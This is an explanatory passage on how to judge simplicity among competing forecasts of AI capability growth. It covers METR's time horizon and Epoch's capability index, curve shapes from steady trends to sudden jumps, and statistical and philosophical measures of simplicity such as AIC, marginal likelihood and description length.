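# How to judge simplicity among competing forecasts of AI capability growth: smooth trends versus sudden jumps

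## The forecasts being compared

Forecasts of AI capability growth use the capabilities of past and current AI models to estimate those of future ones. A forecaster plots a capability measure, which is a number for each model, against the models' release dates, then extends the points with a straight line, a curve that steepens or flattens, a line with a bend, or a line with sudden steps. Several of these shapes usually fit the past data about equally well but give different predictions. Many forecasters pick the simplest one that fits. Whether this is a good rule depends first on what the competing forecasts claim, and then on what "simplest" means.

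Much of the public argument relies on two measures of AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes one, called the time horizon. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, publishes the other, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How the two measures work

The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly software work. One of the easiest asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds; the hardest take a professional many hours. Skilled people worked through most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts that added up to 2,529 hours. For the majority of tasks METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time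 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Each AI model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve, here falling from 1 to 0) to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. For example, a hypothetical model with an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 has a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour one. Its chance is 80% on a task of about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found in real models. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do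 several times faster than people.

The logarithm treats equal ratios as equal steps, so going from 5 to 10 minutes counts the same as going from 5 to 10 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption and found it close to right except for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are barely harder for the AIs.

The ECI is calculated from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and needs no human timings. Each benchmark is scored from 0 to 1 and is informative only for a while, since weak models all score near 0 and strong ones all score near 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the ECI gets around this by fitting all models and benchmarks together, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and slope α.

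expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that climbs from an ECI of 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, Epoch AI interprets only differences between models and relative changes in slope, not single values. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any steady rise in scores over time would not be an assumption of the method.

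Old scores can shift whenever Epoch refits the index. Barry (2026) changed the fitting method to get better-justified error bars, as described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Tim H (2026) soon reported a weakness in the new version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

The two measures are charted on different vertical axes. The time horizon normally goes on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. The ECI goes on an ordinary scale, but its points already sit inside an exponent, so a one-point gain is more like a fixed percentage increase in the time horizon than a fixed number of extra minutes. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule of thumb, a straight line in the ECI and an exponential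 in the time horizon are the same forecast in different units.

### From scores to a forecast

Most forecasts use only the frontier, the best score any model has reached by a given date. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI in December 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 two months later, so it is left out of the series, and the next model included is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6 in March 2025. The forecaster fits a curve to these record scores by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors, and extends the curve to predict later scores.

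Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon by extending a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The best model they tested in early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years, which gives a date in the second half of 2029. Their own range, which allows for uncertainty in the fit, runs from late 2028 to early 2031.

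Epoch AI fits two lines to ECI data as of 1 September 2026. The first covers the 10 record-setters among ordinary language models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6 points a year. The second covers 13 record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and rises 14 points a year from September 2024. Extended to September 2026, the second line is between 165 and 166. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a slightly faster rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, from OpenAI's internal version of the index.

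Time horizons are harder to measure for the most capable models. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 in case growth had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than three and a half doublings. METR's suite had few tasks that long, and a model that solves nearly every task leaves almost no failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reports that the results also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that fixing one modelling mistake cut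 recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the suite then in use, Time Horizon 1.1.

METR published its next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth continues on work that a program can check, but models lag on judgment, and METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and its peers can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this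 task length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate. A week on METR's tasks is also not equivalent to a week of ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from companies' internal data that models reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

### The shapes

Let y be the score on the chosen scale (ECI points or doublings of the time horizon), and let t be the number of years since the record began.

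A steady trend is y = a + bt, with a starting level a and a constant yearly gain b.

On an accelerating curve, the yearly gain keeps growing. In the quadratic, y = a + bt + ct² with c above zero, the gain rises by 2c each year. In the hyperbola, y = a + k/(T − t), it rises so fast that the score becomes infinite at date T. The hyperbola represents feedback, such as AI that speeds up AI research. Nobody expects an infinite score, so the curve must stop holding at some point before T. METR fitted a hyperbola and an unlogged straight line to the horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

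A levelling-off curve flattens towards a ceiling. The usual choice is the logistic, y = a + L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), which is steepest at date m and has its ceiling at a + L. METR declines to fit one to the time horizon because it has seen no slowdown, and because the left half of a logistic looks like an exponential. When the data cover only that half, tiny differences in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

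A trend with a change of slope has the form y = a + bt + d·max(0, t − τ). It rises by b a year before the breakpoint τ and by b + d a year after it, so the line bends at τ but has no gap. A jump adds j to the level from τ onwards without changing the slope, so y = a + bt before τ and y = a + j + bt after it. A change of slope and a jump can also happen together.

The last forecast describes a process in which progress runs at b a year, in addition to jumps of average size J that arrive at random dates, λ a year on average. The expected gain is b + λJ a year, although the actual gain can be well below that in most years.

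The invented series below all start at 100 and all stand at 130 in year 3, which is "today".

| Shape | Equation | Years 0 to 3 | Years 4 to 6 | Yearly gain at year 3 | Reaches 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 100 + 10t | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 140, 150, 160 | 10 | year 5 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | 100 + 7t + t² | 100, 108, 118, 130 | 144, 160, 178 | 13 | year 4.4 |
| Accelerating (hyperbola) | 50 + 400/(8 − t) | 100, 107, 117, 130 | 150, 183, 250 | 16 | year 4 |
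| Levelling-off | 94.2 + 49/(1 + e^(2 − t)) | 100, 107, 119, 130 | 137, 141, 142 | about 10 | never |
| Change of slope | 100 + 8t + 6·max(0, t − 2) | 100, 108, 116, 130 | 144, 158, 172 | 14 | year 4.4 |
| Jump | 100 + 6t, plus 12 from year 2.5 | 100, 106, 112, 130 | 136, 142, 148 | 6 | year 6.3 |
| Further jumps at random | as above, plus more jumps of 12, one every three years on average | 100, 106, 112, 130 | 140, 150, 160 on average | 6 between jumps, 10 on average | between years 3 and 6.3 |

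The quadratic, the hyperbola and the levelling-off curve stay within 2 points of each other up to year 3, but by year 6 they reach 178, 250 and 142 respectively. The uncertainty in real scores is much larger than 2 points. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, for example.

The random-jump forecast has the same average as the steady trend from year 3 onwards, but it is still a different forecast. Over the next three years, it gives a 37% chance of no jump (a score of 148), a 37% chance of one jump (a score of 160), and a 26% chance of two or more jumps (a score of at least 172).

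### Sudden, complex, and still to come

Arguments about these shapes tend to run three distinctions together.

One difference among the forecasts is whether growth is smooth or sudden. Smooth growth can still be fast. The hyperbola has no breaks, and it ends up far above every other forecast in the table. Sudden change is harder to define than it looks, because a frontier series always rises in steps, moving only when somebody releases a better model. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the ECI frontier rose from 130.0 to 136.6 in a day. Calling that rise a jump means claiming that it was too large to be one of the usual steps, which requires a model of the usual steps.

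A forecast's simplicity is separate from its smoothness. A smooth curve can need a dozen parameters to wiggle through every data point, while a series of sudden jumps can follow a short rule such as "add 12 every three years". A forecaster who prefers smooth curves because they are simple therefore also has to defend the assumption that they are simple.

The distinction between a past break and a future one causes the most trouble. After the breakpoint, the change-of-slope row in the table follows the straight line 88 + 14t. A forecaster who accepts the bend in year 2 and extends the series from year 3 is therefore forecasting a steady trend, with a steeper slope than before. Epoch treats the ECI this way. Its two lines differ in slope and, in September 2024, by nearly 5 points in level, so in the terms used here they describe a jump and a change of slope together. Yet the projection from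 the later line is straight, reaching 170 on 1 January 2027 with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. That interval allows for measurement error and for the scatter of models around the line, but not for another break.

A forecaster who accepts that a jump happened in the past therefore need not predict more, although a process that jumped once can jump again. If jumps come once a decade on average, the chance of seeing exactly one in three years is 22%; if they come once a year, it is 15%. Seeing one jump in three years therefore barely helps distinguish the two rates, but they lead to very different forecasts. If each jump adds 12 points to a steady gain of 6 points a year, the average annual gain is about 7 points at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one. A forecast of further jumps needs more evidence of their frequency than a single past jump.

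Even after a trend breaks, it can be unclear for months what kind of break it was. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), grants that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with growth otherwise at the old rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The distinction matters because a single jump would put Anthropic a fixed distance ahead of its old trend, while a faster growth rate would widen that lead every month.

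### Two questions to put to a forecast

People use these forecasts to estimate how fast progress is now (the slope of the curve at today's date) and when a capability measure will reach some level that matters (the threshold date). The last two columns of the table give both for the invented series. Forecasts with the same current rate can have different threshold dates. The steady trend and the levelling-off curve both rise about 10 points a year now, but the steady trend reaches 150 in year 5 and the levelling-off curve never does. The quadratic and the change of slope have different shapes but nearly the same rate and the same threshold date, and they disagree only further out. Two forecasters who both measure 6 points a year between jumps can expect 150 at quite different times, because one expects more jumps and the other thinks they are over.

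## What "simple" means and how it is measured

Past data alone can't settle which of these forecasts to use. *Preferring Simplicity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2009) illustrates this with two commuters who record whether a bus runs in six consecutive 12-hour periods and get 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Sally concludes that the bus runs every second period and expects that to continue. Lisa thinks any rule that fits the data is as good as any other, and nothing in the record shows that she is wrong. She picks the binary digits of 43/128, which also begin 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so she expects 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 next. Had she picked 42/128, she would have predicted that the bus would never run again.

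Gilboa and Samuelson conclude that learning requires some preference among theories that doesn't come from the data. They mainly interpret it as a preference for simplicity, but note that plausibility, aesthetic taste or a Bayesian prior could play the same role.

A forecaster who calls a forecast simple can mean that it has few adjustable parameters, a high marginal likelihood, or a short description, or that it assumes few causes. A forecasting procedure, such as "repeat last year's gain", can also be simple, whatever shape it produces. The definitions below distinguish models from hypotheses. A model here is a statistical model, not an AI model, and means a whole family of curves, such as all straight lines. A hypothesis is one member of the family, such as 100 + 10t.

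### Few adjustable parameters

A straight line has two adjustable parameters, its starting level and its slope, and a quadratic has three. Extra parameters never worsen the best fit to past data, and a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point. Such a curve usually predicts new data badly because it fits the noise as well as the pattern, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

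The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria guard against it by combining fit and parameter count in one score:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of data points. L is the likelihood of the best-fitting curve, meaning the probability (or probability density) of the observed data if that curve plus random scatter had produced them. Lower scores are better. Each extra parameter adds 2 to AIC and ln n to BIC, so BIC has the heavier penalty from eight data points upwards. If the forecaster also estimates the size of the scatter, that is one more parameter. For short series, statisticians add a correction to AIC:

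corrected AIC = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The correction is negligible when n is large and grows quickly as k approaches n.

Suppose a forecaster has 12 record scores and compares a steady trend (k = 3, counting the scatter) with a change of slope (k = 5). The bent line's penalty is higher by 4 in AIC, 5 in BIC and 11 in corrected AIC. If the errors are normally distributed, the bend has to reduce the sum of squared errors by 28% to be preferred under AIC, 34% under BIC and 60% under corrected AIC. With so few points, the choice of criterion can easily decide the result.

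The statistician Hirotugu Akaike provided an argument for why the number of parameters in a model should matter, which supports a mechanical rule called AIC. Philosophers had long treated simplicity as a matter for deep insight. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, recalls that AIC was a revelation to them when Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought it to their attention in 1994.

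*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) describes a model's predictive accuracy as how well its best-fitting curve for one data set predicts fresh data from the same unknown source, measured by log-likelihood and averaged over many such pairs of data sets. Akaike showed that when the data set is large, ln L − k is an approximately unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy, where L is the likelihood of the best-fitting curve on the original data and k is the number of parameters. This estimate is minus half the AIC. It subtracts k because the fit to the original data overstates predictive accuracy by about one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, since each parameter has partly fitted noise that won't recur.

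This argument assumes that the fresh data come from the same source as the old, that the data set is large compared with k, and that the likelihood has a single well-behaved peak. It doesn't assume that the world is simple or that simple theories are more likely to be true. The same-source assumption is a problem for forecasters, because fresh data in Akaike's sense are like a second set of measurements over the same range of dates, while a forecast concerns later dates. A low AIC is therefore good evidence that a curve isn't fitted to noise, but much weaker evidence that later data will follow the curve.

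Forster and Sober themselves raised a further difficulty, which they called the sub-family problem. Suppose the candidates are polynomials up to the cubic, and the quadratic has the lowest AIC. The best cubic fits the data at least as well as the best quadratic. If someone fixes that cubic's coefficients and presents the result as a model with only one member, it has no adjustable parameters. Its k is therefore 0, the penalty disappears, and it now has the lowest AIC, even though the curve is the same overfitted cubic as before.

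They answered that someone can know that an estimate is off even when the method behind it is right on average. In their example, a kitchen scale reads 7 kg, and someone adds 10 kg if a coin lands heads or subtracts 10 kg if it lands tails. The results average out correctly over many tosses, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kg is too high. Fatollahi and Alishahi find this answer unsatisfactory because it would also discredit a cubic that someone had proposed on theoretical grounds before seeing the data. They argue instead that there must be a reason to include each candidate that doesn't depend on the current data. A forecaster breaks this rule by designing a curve to match the chart, or by trying so many curves that one is bound to fit. A forecaster who reads the date of a break off the chart and doesn't count it as a parameter makes a smaller version of the same mistake.

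### High marginal likelihood

AIC uses only the best-fitting curve in a model. The marginal likelihood is an average over all of them:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ) w(θ) dθ

D stands for the data, M for the model and θ for its parameter values. The prior, w(θ), is the weight the forecaster gave each set of values before seeing the data.

A model has a high marginal likelihood when it concentrates its probability on a narrow range of outcomes that includes the actual result. Suppose one model spreads its probability for next year's score evenly between 138 and 142, and a more flexible one spreads it evenly between 120 and 200. The probability per point is 1/4 in the narrow model and 1/80 in the flexible one. If the score is 140, the narrow model's marginal likelihood is 20 times higher, although both models allowed for the result. If the score is 170, the narrow model is refuted. A flexible model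 can't give a high probability to each of the many outcomes it allows, because probabilities have to add up to one.

The physicist David MacKay did much to popularize this argument. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) notes that people often defend it on aesthetic grounds. Bayesian comparison doesn't need that defence because, as MacKay put it in an earlier paper, it "automatically embodies Occam's razor". Even if a forecaster gives every model the same prior probability, flexible models score lower whenever the data don't require their flexibility.

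The size of the penalty depends on the prior. *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011) gives the marginal likelihood as the best-fit likelihood times an Occam factor. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* explains that, for one extra parameter, this factor is roughly the range of values the data still permit divided by the range the prior allowed. For example, a forecaster adds a change of slope at a known date and, before seeing the data, considers any change between −20 and +20 points a year equally likely. If her estimate from the data is 5, give or take 2, the Occam factor is about 1/8, so the change of slope has to raise the best-fit likelihood at least eightfold to be worth including.

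If she had allowed for changes between −200 and +200, the bend would need an 80-fold improvement, while with a prior from 0 to 10 it would need only a twofold one. The data and the bent line are the same in all three cases, and this dependence on the prior is the most common practical objection to the measure. BIC avoids it by leaving out the prior's range. It is a large-sample approximation to −2 times the log of the marginal likelihood, which amounts to an Occam factor of 1/√n per parameter, or about 1/3.5 with 12 data points. But a forecaster who expects changes of slope to be small will get the wrong penalty.

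Marginal likelihood also barely penalizes a parameter that the data hardly narrow down, because its Occam factor is close to 1, whereas a parameter count wrongly treats it like any other. MacKay (1991) derived an effective number of parameters that includes only those the data determine. For example, past scores hardly constrain the ceiling of a levelling-off curve until growth slows, so including a ceiling barely lowers the marginal likelihood. This measure therefore doesn't support rejecting a levelling-off curve because it has too many parameters.

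A deeper objection concerns what the equal prior probabilities mean. Every straight line is also a quadratic whose squared term is zero, so the claim that some quadratic is true can't be less probable than the claim that some straight line is true, whatever the data. The usual repair, discussed by Fatollahi and Alishahi, is to remove the straight lines from the quadratic model so that the two no longer overlap. Forster and Sober replied that this changes the question, since scientists prefer lines to quadratics in general, not just to quadratics with the lines removed.

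The repair introduces a preference for simplicity by giving half the prior probability to straight lines and half to all curves with some bend, which treats exact straightness as a serious possibility. A forecaster who started with a smooth spread of probability over all quadratics would give exact straightness zero probability. The Occam factor follows from the mathematics, but reserving a large share of the prior for straight lines is an assumption.

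### Short description

A description can be short because the data contain a pattern. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of 10,000 binary digits that repeat 0001 over and over. A one-line program can print them. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is almost certain to be about as long as the list itself. Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a method for choosing between models in 1978, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) recounts, and called it minimum description length (MDL). The best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest total

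L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. L(D | H) equals −log₂ P(D | H), so a better fit means fewer bits. For a forecast, L(H) covers the coefficients of the curve, and L(D | H) covers the distances between the curve and the actual scores.

The weak point of this early version is that L(H) depends on how the forecaster encodes the parameters. If each coefficient is written with 10 bits, the two extra parameters of a bent line add 20 bits, and the bend has to make the data about a million times more probable to offset them. With a code of about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, the two parameters add only 3.6 bits for 12 data points, and a twelvefold improvement is enough. In large samples, ½ log₂ n is the usual code length for a parameter, which is the BIC penalty in different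 units.

Rissanen later removed the arbitrary choice by replacing L(H) with a number that depends on the model as a whole, which he called its parametric complexity. To calculate it, one finds the highest probability that any hypothesis in the model gives to each data set that could have occurred, adds up these probabilities, and takes the logarithm. A model that can fit many different data sets has a high total. For example, a model with eight hypotheses, no two of which could produce the same data set, has a complexity of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

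Two models with the same number of parameters can differ widely in parametric complexity. In Grünwald's example, Stevens' law, y = axᵇ, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), each use two parameters to relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it seems. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many noisy samples of four data points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law still fitted better 67% of the time. AIC and BIC can't correct for this because both laws have the same number of parameters, but parametric complexity can because it is higher for Stevens' law. Series of AI record scores are short enough for such differences to matter, and a hyperbola and a quadratic may differ in flexibility even if each has three parameters.

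A short description is desirable because it reflects good prediction. The probability of a whole series equals the probability of its first score, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. So if a forecaster predicts each score from the ones before it, and the penalty each time is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual result, the total penalty equals the description length of the series. Predicting scores in sequence is closer to what a forecaster does than predicting Akaike's imagined second sample, but the total still measures predictions of past scores.

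Grünwald answers critics who question the use of simple models in a complex world by saying that MDL is a strategy for small samples and doesn't assume simple models are more likely to be true. He gives the example of data that follow the curve eˣ, which no polynomial matches exactly. MDL selects a low-degree polynomial when there are few data points, and higher degrees that come ever closer to the true curve as data are added. However, x always lies between −1 and 1 in his example. The quadratic 0.99 + 1.13x + 0.54x² stays within 0.06 of eˣ over that interval, but at x = 3 it gives about 9, when the true value is about 20. Grünwald's defence works for predictions inside the range of the data, and forecasts of AI progress lie outside it.

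### The shortest program

The ideal form of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, which allows any pattern that a computer can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a series x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, one of three people who arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, based a theory of prediction on it.

If a computer runs programs made of random bits, a particular program of m bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵐ, since each bit has to match. Series that short programs can print are therefore far more likely to appear than series that need long ones. The probability of a series x is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. To forecast, one keeps all the programs that reproduce the data so far, weights each by 2⁻ᵐ, and looks at what they print next.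 A program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight.

Nobody can carry this out exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every series. K(x) also depends on the programming language. A famous theorem puts a limit on the damage: for any two general-purpose languages, the values of K differ by at most a constant, however long the series. For long series the constant hardly matters. But 20 scores at 10 bits each amount to only 200 bits, and the constant can be of that size or larger. A language with a built-in command for hyperbolas would make hyperbolas simple. Grünwald lists this dependence on arbitrary details of syntax as one of two reasons why the ideal version is unusable in practice. (Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction raises a similar difficulty about ordinary vocabulary.)

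Solomonoff's argument can also be criticized as circular. It assumes that the data come from a computation, and that programs occur as often as random bits would produce them. The second assumption already gives short programs more weight, so it can't also be evidence that simple explanations are more probable.

Gilboa and Samuelson try to justify simplicity without any such prior. Their reasoner tries theories in order, starting with the simplest, and drops each one when it fails. If the true theory is on the list, she reaches it after finitely many failures and predicts perfectly from then on. Someone who considers all the surviving theories equally good may never settle on the true one. The argument assumes unlimited patience, which is far from the situation of a forecaster with 20 data points. It also assumes that the world isn't what they call a "simplicity trap", one set up to mislead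 people who prefer simple theories. The argument would also work for any other fixed order that eventually reaches every theory, so it makes a good case for having an order but a much weaker one for putting simple theories first.

Real data could in principle resolve this circularity, and some evidence exists. *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series* (Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi, 2022) analyzed about 36,000 World Bank series on subjects such as health, energy and education. The researchers converted 15 consecutive years of each series into a string of ones and zeros, for example by writing 1 for years above the series' average and 0 for the rest. Strings that were easier to compress tended to be more common. From estimated complexity alone, the researchers could tell which of two strings was more common about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But any quantity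 that drifts slowly will spend long runs above or below its average, so part of the result may reflect slow drift. The strings also record only the rough shape of a series, and can't distinguish a straight line from a hyperbola. Dingle and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that random programs give the correct prior for time series.

### Few assumptions about causes

Simplicity can also concern what a theory claims exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes theories with fewer entities, causes or processes from theories with fewer adjustable parameters. For a forecast, the measure is how many independent causal claims, beyond those people already accept, must be true for it to come true. This measure has no standard formula.

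The argument for this kind of simplicity comes from elementary probability. If a forecast needs three independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. For a forecast that needs only one of them, the chance is 80%. The argument depends on the assumptions being independent and on the forecast failing if any one of them is false.

Counting causes is harder than counting parameters. Some people count "AI speeds up AI research" as one assumption, while others count three: AI writes useful code, the code leads to better experiments, and enough computing power is available to run them. The probability argument also holds reliably only when one forecast's assumptions include all of the other's. Otherwise the forecast with more assumptions can be more probable, as when three near-certain assumptions are compared with one doubtful one.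 But unlike the statistical scores, this measure can supply the reason that Fatollahi and Alishahi require for including a model, which must be independent of the data. Knowledge of a cause is the most obvious such reason. A forecaster who expected, before seeing the data, that reasoning models would speed up progress can therefore justify including a change of slope.

### Three hard cases

The hyperbola from the earlier table, 50 + 400/(8 − t), has three adjustable parameters, and a trend with a change of slope has four. If the two fit 12 scores equally well, the hyperbola does better by 2 points on AIC, 2.5 on BIC and 6.3 on corrected AIC. Yet it reaches infinity in year 8. None of these criteria penalizes that, because they use only the fit to past data and the number of parameters. Description length doesn't penalize it either, since the formula for a hyperbola is short.

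A Bayesian could give the hyperbola a low prior probability because it can't be literally true, but that judgment about the world isn't part of the Occam factor. A more useful response is to add a level at which the hyperbolic growth stops. The curve then has four parameters, the same as the bent line, so it loses its advantage in parameter count. Its marginal likelihood hardly changes, because the past data don't constrain a stopping level far above the current score. For the same reason, the data can't help the forecaster choose the level, even though most of the long-range forecast depends on it.

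A model with a single parameter can be very flexible, as the sine wave sin(ωt) shows. Suppose the task is only to label each date "up" or "down", according to whether the wave is above or below zero. For the dates 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, ω = 101π gives up, down, up, and ω = 1011π gives down, up, down. A 1 in the tens, hundreds or thousands place of ω/π makes the label of the first, second or third date "down", and a 0 makes it "up". The same method works for longer lists of dates spaced this way, so adjusting ω can reproduce any set of labels. Almost any pattern is also possible on irregularly spaced dates, but even spacing rules some patterns out. For example, no value of ω gives up, up, down, up at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

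The AIC penalty for this wave is 2, however many labels it reproduces, and Akaike's argument for that penalty fails here because the likelihood has countless separate peaks. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, warn that a model can fit well because of properties unrelated to how close it is to the truth, and the wave is an extreme example. Description length penalizes the wave correctly. If the wave can perfectly reproduce all 2ⁿ possible sets of n labels, the sum in Rissanen's formula is 2ⁿ and the parametric complexity is n bits. Listing the labels also takes n bits, so using the wave does not compress them. Marginal likelihood gives nearly the same result when the prior covers a wide range of frequencies, since only about one frequency in 2ⁿ matches the data.

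A short program can also produce a jagged series. The logistic map (not the logistic curve used for levelling-off forecasts) calculates each value by multiplying the previous value, x, by 1 − x and then by a constant μ. With μ = 4 and a starting value of 0.3, the series runs 0.30, 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09, 0.32, 0.87. It never settles down, though the rule and the starting value fit on one line and no special event causes any of the sudden changes.

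Such a rule is hard to find because a small error in the starting value ruins the forecast within a few steps. If the series starts at 0.301 instead of 0.3, the tenth step gives 0.62 instead of 0.04. A long series from an arbitrary start also needs a starting value with many digits, which lengthens the description. *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map* (Hamzi and Dingle, 2024) reports that when μ is near 4, simple patterns are no more common than complex ones in the map's output. Simple patterns are therefore not necessarily more likely, even when the rule that produces them is simple.

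### The measures side by side

The table applies all four measures to the forecast shapes. The penalties assume 12 data points and count the scatter as one more parameter. For random jumps, the parameter count assumes that the forecaster averages over the dates and sizes of individual jumps instead of fitting each one. The penalties cover only complexity, so a shape with a higher penalty can still win if it fits the data well enough.

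| Shape | Curve parameters | Penalty: AIC / corrected AIC / BIC | Marginal likelihood | Description length | Causes assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 2 | 6 / 9 / 7.5 | High if the scores lie near a line, since the bet is narrow | Shortest | One steady driver, or several that balance |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | 3 | 8 / 13.7 / 9.9 | Slightly lower if the prior allows only mild curvature | Short | A driver that keeps getting stronger |
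| Accelerating (hyperbola) | 3, or 4 with a stopping level | 8 / 13.7 / 9.9 without a stopping level | Depends on the prior for the infinite date; a stopping level costs little | Short, and longer with a stopping level | Feedback, and something that ends it |
| Levelling-off | 4 | 10 / 20 / 12.4 | Little lost on the ceiling until growth slows | Medium | Growth and a limit |
| Change of slope | 4 | 10 / 20 / 12.4 | Lower the more dates and slopes the prior allowed | Includes the date and size of the bend | A lasting change at one date |
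| Jump | 4 | 10 / 20 / 12.4 | Lower the more dates and sizes the prior allowed | Includes the date and size of the jump | A single event |
| Jump and change of slope | 5 | 12 / 28.8 / 14.9 | Lower still, with a prior range for each effect | Longest of the fitted curves | One event with two effects, or two events |
| Further jumps at random | 4 | 10 / 20 / 12.4 | Low if the scores stay close to a line, since the bets are wide | Short rule, plus bits for each past jump | A recurring source of breakthroughs |

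## What a break in the trend costs

The penalties in that table count the date of a break as one ordinary parameter. With real data, this choice can determine whether a trend with a break scores better than a straight line. The comparison is close for Epoch's claim that progress on the ECI almost doubled in speed in April 2024.

### Epoch's April 2024 breakpoint

The standard ECI starts in 2023, so it has little data from before 2024. Epoch AI therefore required fewer benchmark scores for older models and refitted the index back to December 2021. The refitted index covers 149 models up to December 2025, 17 of which set a record on release. Epoch fitted both a steady trend and a continuous line that bends once to the 17 record scores. To place the bend, it tried 5,000 candidate dates, found the best-fitting slopes for each, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The candidates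 ran only from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the dates because Epoch assumed there was no break near either end.

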